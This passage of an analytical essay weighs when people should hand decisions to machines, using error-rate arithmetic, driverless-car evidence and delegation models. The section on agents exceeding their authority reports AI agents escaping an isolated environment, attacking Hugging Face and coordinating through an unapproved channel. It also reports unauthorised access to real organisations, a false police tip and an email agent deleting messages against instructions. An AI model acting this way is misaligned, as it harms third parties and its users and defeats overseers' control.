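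He argues that there is a limit to how bad an intelligent, balanced person's decisions will be. People are biased and get tired, but in fairly predictable ways, so others can allow for their faults. A machine's errors can be much stranger. In one of his examples, two pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies up to $23 million. One program set its price just below the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. A human bookseller would have noticed long before the price reached $1 million.

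The failure was bizarre, but it did little harm, because nobody had to buy the book.

### Whether human errors have limits

A commenter on the post replied that human errors aren't bounded either, because people can be spiteful or change suddenly for no obvious reason, and only a lack of means stops someone bent on destruction. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. This case doesn't refute OHeigeartaigh's claim, which covers only balanced people, but the passengers couldn't have known whether their pilot was balanced.

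The commenter's point about means suggests that limited power restrains people at least as much as good judgement does. A careless loan officer approves one bad loan at a time, and a colleague may notice the mistakes by the tenth. Designers can also restrain a machine by limiting what it can do. If each bookseller had set a maximum price of $200, the programs would have stopped raising their prices at that point.

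If the harm from a machine's worst failure were unlimited, even the smallest chance of it would outweigh every benefit. The same reasoning would rule out human decision-makers, who could also cause a disaster. To choose between them, we have to estimate how often each fails and how much harm the failures do.

### The break-even cost

Suppose a person gets 5% of decisions wrong, and each error costs 1 unit. A machine makes ordinary errors in 1% of decisions, also at a cost of 1, and fails disastrously in 0.01%, at a cost of *L*. The average cost per decision is

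person: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

machine: 0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × *L*

The machine is better on average only if 0.0001 × *L* is less than 0.04, so *L* must be below 400. If an ordinary error costs $100, a disaster must cost less than $40,000. That is probably true for a program that books holidays, but it may not be for one that controls a company's bank account.

The commenter's objection changes this result. If the person also fails disastrously in 0.005% of decisions, the machine's disadvantage is only the difference between the two disaster rates, and the break-even value of *L* doubles to 800. If the person fails disastrously as often as the machine, the machine is better no matter how large *L* is.

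Someone may also reasonably refuse a machine that is better on average. At *L* = 300, the machine loses an average of 0.04 units per decision and the person 0.05, but a single loss of 300 units might ruin a household. An insurer that covers thousands of households can base its decisions on the average loss, so a household that can insure against such a loss has less reason to refuse the machine.

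### What a clean record proves

All this depends on knowing how often the machine fails disastrously. Suppose it has made *n* decisions without a disaster. If its true disaster rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Excluding a disaster rate of 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a disaster. Ten thousand would not be enough, because a machine with that rate has a 37% chance of completing them without a disaster. If one disaster occurs during the trials, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

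Higher stakes require longer records. In the example, the disaster rate has to be below 0.04/*L*, so the number of clean trials needed is 3*L*/0.04, or 75*L*. That is the same 30,000 trials for *L* = 400, and 750,000 for *L* = 10,000.

Researchers use this rule to assess new drugs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. A driver who wants to know how safe a car is in snow should therefore count only snowy trips. If 3,000 of 30,000 clean trips were in snow, the upper limit for snow is 0.1%, ten times the limit for all trips. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of no adverse events also depends on how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

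Excluding a rate with 95% confidence is a stricter standard than the break-even calculation requires, because the average loss depends on the best estimate of the rate. Someone who initially considers every possible rate equally likely should estimate it at about 1/*n* after *n* clean trials, or 0.01% after 10,000. The stricter standard makes sense when waiting does little harm. Individual people rarely meet it. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year for 30 years completes only 6,000. But patients can rely on the record of surgeons in general, while a new kind of machine may have no comparable record.

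### How many miles prove a car safe

Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a company would have to drive driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

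Real driverless cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so the company would have to estimate their death rate, not just rule out a particular rate. If the cars killed people about as often as human drivers do, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need some 400 years to drive. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer crashes to count.

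Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't prove the cars safe before the public used them. Ten years later, Waymo's cars have covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in the calculation, but Waymo reached that total by opening its service to the public. Its passengers and other road users bore some of the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out. The miles also come from successive versions of the software, whereas the 3/*n* rule holds only if the machine stays the same.

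Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended new ways of testing and regulations that can change with the technology. A city might allow a few cars at first and more as their record grows. This limits how many people face the risk of a disaster while there is little evidence, though it doesn't eliminate the risk.

### AI agents that exceed their authority

AI agents have a shorter track record, and in 2026 several of them did things nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's account and an analysis by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research.

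The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were affected. That is about 0.004%, less than half the invented disaster rate of 0.01%.

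This figure is a poor estimate of the risk in ordinary use. The runs were cybersecurity tests, in which models practise attacking systems, and few users ask for that. The six runs also belonged to three incidents, so they weren't six independent failures. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review. Anthropic maintains that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises it had given them. In one case, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. A designer needs to know whether a model pursued a forbidden goal or misread its situation, because the remedies differ, but the distinction matters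 much less to the organisation whose systems the model entered.

Smaller oversteps are far more common, at least in tests. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on security tasks with stated limits. When an agent could reach its goal only by crossing a limit, it did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models of very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the limits, so a high ability score doesn't show that a model will stay within its authority. *ScopeBench* also found 331 violations in runs where the agent hadn't submitted an answer, which checking only the answers would have missed.

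Most oversteps probably do little harm. But if agents overstep in one run in five, and just one in 2,000 of those oversteps is disastrous, then one run in 10,000 ends in disaster. These tests don't measure how often an overstep is disastrous.

Reports from outside such tests show what can happen, but not how often. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* says that by May 2026 METR had collected 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, in which agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form against instructions. Calculating a rate from such cases would also require knowing how many runs went well. The rate may change quickly, since OpenAI has published plans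 for better containment and monitoring, while users are giving agents access to more of their accounts.

A user doesn't have to wait for a reliable rate, because they can reduce *L*. If an agent can only draft emails for its user to send, even frequent oversteps will do little harm.

### Machines that fail together

The break-even calculation treats each failure as a separate event. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars operate in a city, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing badly on any given day. If they fail independently, there will be about one failure a day and hardly ever more than five. If they instead share a flaw that a rare condition triggers in all of them at once, all 10,000 will fail on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. Both patterns average one failure a day, but the hospitals could cope only with the first.

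A mild version of this happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and many Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. They caused congestion rather than deaths, partly because stopping is a fairly safe way for a car to fail.

AI agents can also influence one another. Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach* reports that in OpenAI's July test, about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some safeguards were off or ineffective, and some tasks encouraged the agents to look for another route, so ordinary agents may behave better. Still, the case is a warning against relying on one copy of a model to check another, because the check adds nothing if both make the same mistake.

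A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when machines share the same flaws. If 30,000 identical cars cross a city safely on one sunny day, that is hardly a better test for a flaw triggered only by ice than a single car's trip would be.

The commenter on the Oxford post pointed out that a machine repeats its mistake until someone reprograms it, but can then stop making it. This gives identical machines an advantage, because one software update can correct every car in a fleet, while human drivers have to learn one at a time.

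The chance that thousands of driverless taxis will fail on the same day hardly changes a passenger's own risk, so it gives the passenger little reason to refuse a ride. A city has much more reason to worry, and could license several companies with different software or limit the size of each fleet.

### When the maker has other interests

A machine's accuracy is measured against a goal, and its maker often chooses that goal. Suppose a travel company's program finds the best flight 98% of the time by the company's own measure. The company earns a commission from one airline, so it counts that airline's flights as best even if they cost $30 more. The 98% may be correct, but it doesn't measure how often travellers get the cheapest suitable flight.

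The maker may also control the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki forum, where researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it had already shared similar ones. That may be a fair reason if the aim is to explain what can go wrong, but anyone estimating how often agents fail has to count similar incidents too.

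Companies also decide which incidents count as machine failures. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an agent that posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee using it. An engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they weren't authorized to see. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer should have checked the answer. Both the agent and the engineer contributed to the exposure, but a company that counts such cases as human error will report a lower failure rate for its machine.

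If a maker reports selectively, publishing only one disaster in four, 30,000 trials without a published disaster provide no more evidence of safety than 7,500 trials with full reporting, and the upper limit on the disaster rate rises from 0.01% to 0.04%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their incidents and brought in METR. But a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, complains that Anthropic withheld information they had asked for, and that an incident in April went undetected for about three months. Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute.

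### Taking a decision back

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing until she agreed. It had worked well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. According to SmarterArticles, the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed her much larger real inbox to fit the model's memory, and it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

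The agent's good record came from an easier task than the one she gave it. She could override it in principle, but the override wasn't within reach when she needed it.

Even a working override can't undo some actions. In another case from Mint, Meta's Muse agent accepted $600 for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had set a permission to "always", thinking the agent would still ask him about offers. He could try to cancel the sale, but the buyer would still know his address.

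*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures in work that users had handed to agents. In 276 cases (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have gone ahead. People may be more likely to complain about damage than about needless questions, so these counts don't show that agents ask too rarely overall. But it still makes sense to set an agent to ask too often, because a step taken without asking can hurt the user much more than losing a few seconds to a needless question.

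People can also find it hard to reverse the whole arrangement. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a machine will save 4 units a year and a 30% chance that it will cost 20. Over ten years with no way back, the average result is

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 200 = −32

If the user can tell after a year which kind of machine it is, and can then go back to deciding alone, the average result is

0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = +22

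Someone can therefore reasonably accept a machine for a trial year and refuse it as a permanent replacement. The trial is worthwhile only if the old system can be restored afterward. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to make a decision can't easily go back, and staff who remain may lose the skill, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. A trial year, like a passenger's year of uneventful taxi rides, also reveals only common faults.

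### The cases people hand over

A machine's average accuracy is measured over every case in a test, but people rarely hand over every case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who groups cases by what they can observe and hands over a group if the machine does better on it than they do. Neither the person nor the machine can observe everything. A driver may not know about a hidden driveway ahead, and the car's computer may lack the information that a sports event is about to fill the streets.

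One of their examples is an agent that books flights. It must set the highest fare worth paying, which is $300 for holidays and $500 for business trips, but it can't tell which kind of trip it is booking. Their model measures error as the squared difference from the right answer. If both kinds of trip are equally common, the most accurate single answer is $400, with an average squared error of 10,000. But suppose users book business trips themselves, because they know their employers' rules. An agent that always answers $300 would then be right about every trip it books, although its average squared error over all trips would be 20,000. Someone who chose between the two agents by overall accuracy would pick the $400 one, which would be off by $100 on every trip it booked.

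Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best agent to hand decisions to can have an arbitrarily large advantage over the agent that is most accurate overall. Designers can improve an agent by repeatedly retraining it on the cases that users give it. In simulations, this often worked quite well but didn't always produce the best agent.

Users can make the opposite mistake by handing over the cases they find hardest. Suppose 90% of someone's decisions are routine and 10% are unusual, with these rates of correct decisions:

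| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Machine | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |

The machine is more accurate overall, but if the person hands over only the unusual cases, together they decide 92.5% of cases correctly, which is worse than the person would do alone. If the person hands over only the routine cases, they decide 97.6% correctly. It is therefore rational for the person to refuse to hand over the unusual cases.

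### A test for refusing

Refusing a more accurate machine also does harm, which grows while people wait for better evidence. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, compared allowing driverless cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waiting didn't reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions the researchers explored, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. They thought waiting might do about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record suggests they were too pessimistic about that, since its cars became much safer than human drivers while covering a tiny share of American mileage. But the same record also weakens the case for waiting longer on the streets where Waymo established it.

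For someone who cares about the outcome more than about deciding for its own sake, refusing a more accurate machine costs more than it protects when the following conditions hold:

1. The machine's record comes from the kind of case they would hand over, and someone other than the maker can check it.
2. They can put a limit on the cost of its worst failure, for example by restricting what it can spend, delete or disclose.
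3. The evidence makes that failure rarer than the break-even rate, which is the average saving from fewer ordinary errors divided by the extra cost of the failure. If people cause the same disaster, only the machine's additional risk counts.
4. They can stop the machine in time or undo what it does, unless the human alternative carries a similar risk of permanent harm.
5. Its goal is close enough to theirs that "more accurate" means better for them and for anyone else their decision affects.

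If a condition fails, it often makes sense for people to limit the machine's role rather than refuse it entirely. They might decide unusual cases themselves, accept the machine for a trial period, or let it propose actions without carrying them out.

Someone who wants a safe ride on a dry city street can apply this to a driverless taxi. The worst outcome is death, which a human driver can also cause, so the passenger needs to compare how often each does. There is still little evidence on deaths, but the taxis have so many fewer serious crashes that those crashes would have to be far deadlier than human drivers' to make a ride more dangerous overall. A passenger who refuses for safety's sake, without evidence that they are, is probably accepting more danger than they avoid.

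An AI agent with full control of someone's email currently fails the test. Its user can't put a clear limit on the damage, may be unable to stop it in time, and has no reliable estimate of how often the agent does something disastrous. If the user removes its ability to delete and send emails, the worst it can do is waste their time with bad suggestions, and the user can find out within a few weeks whether it does.
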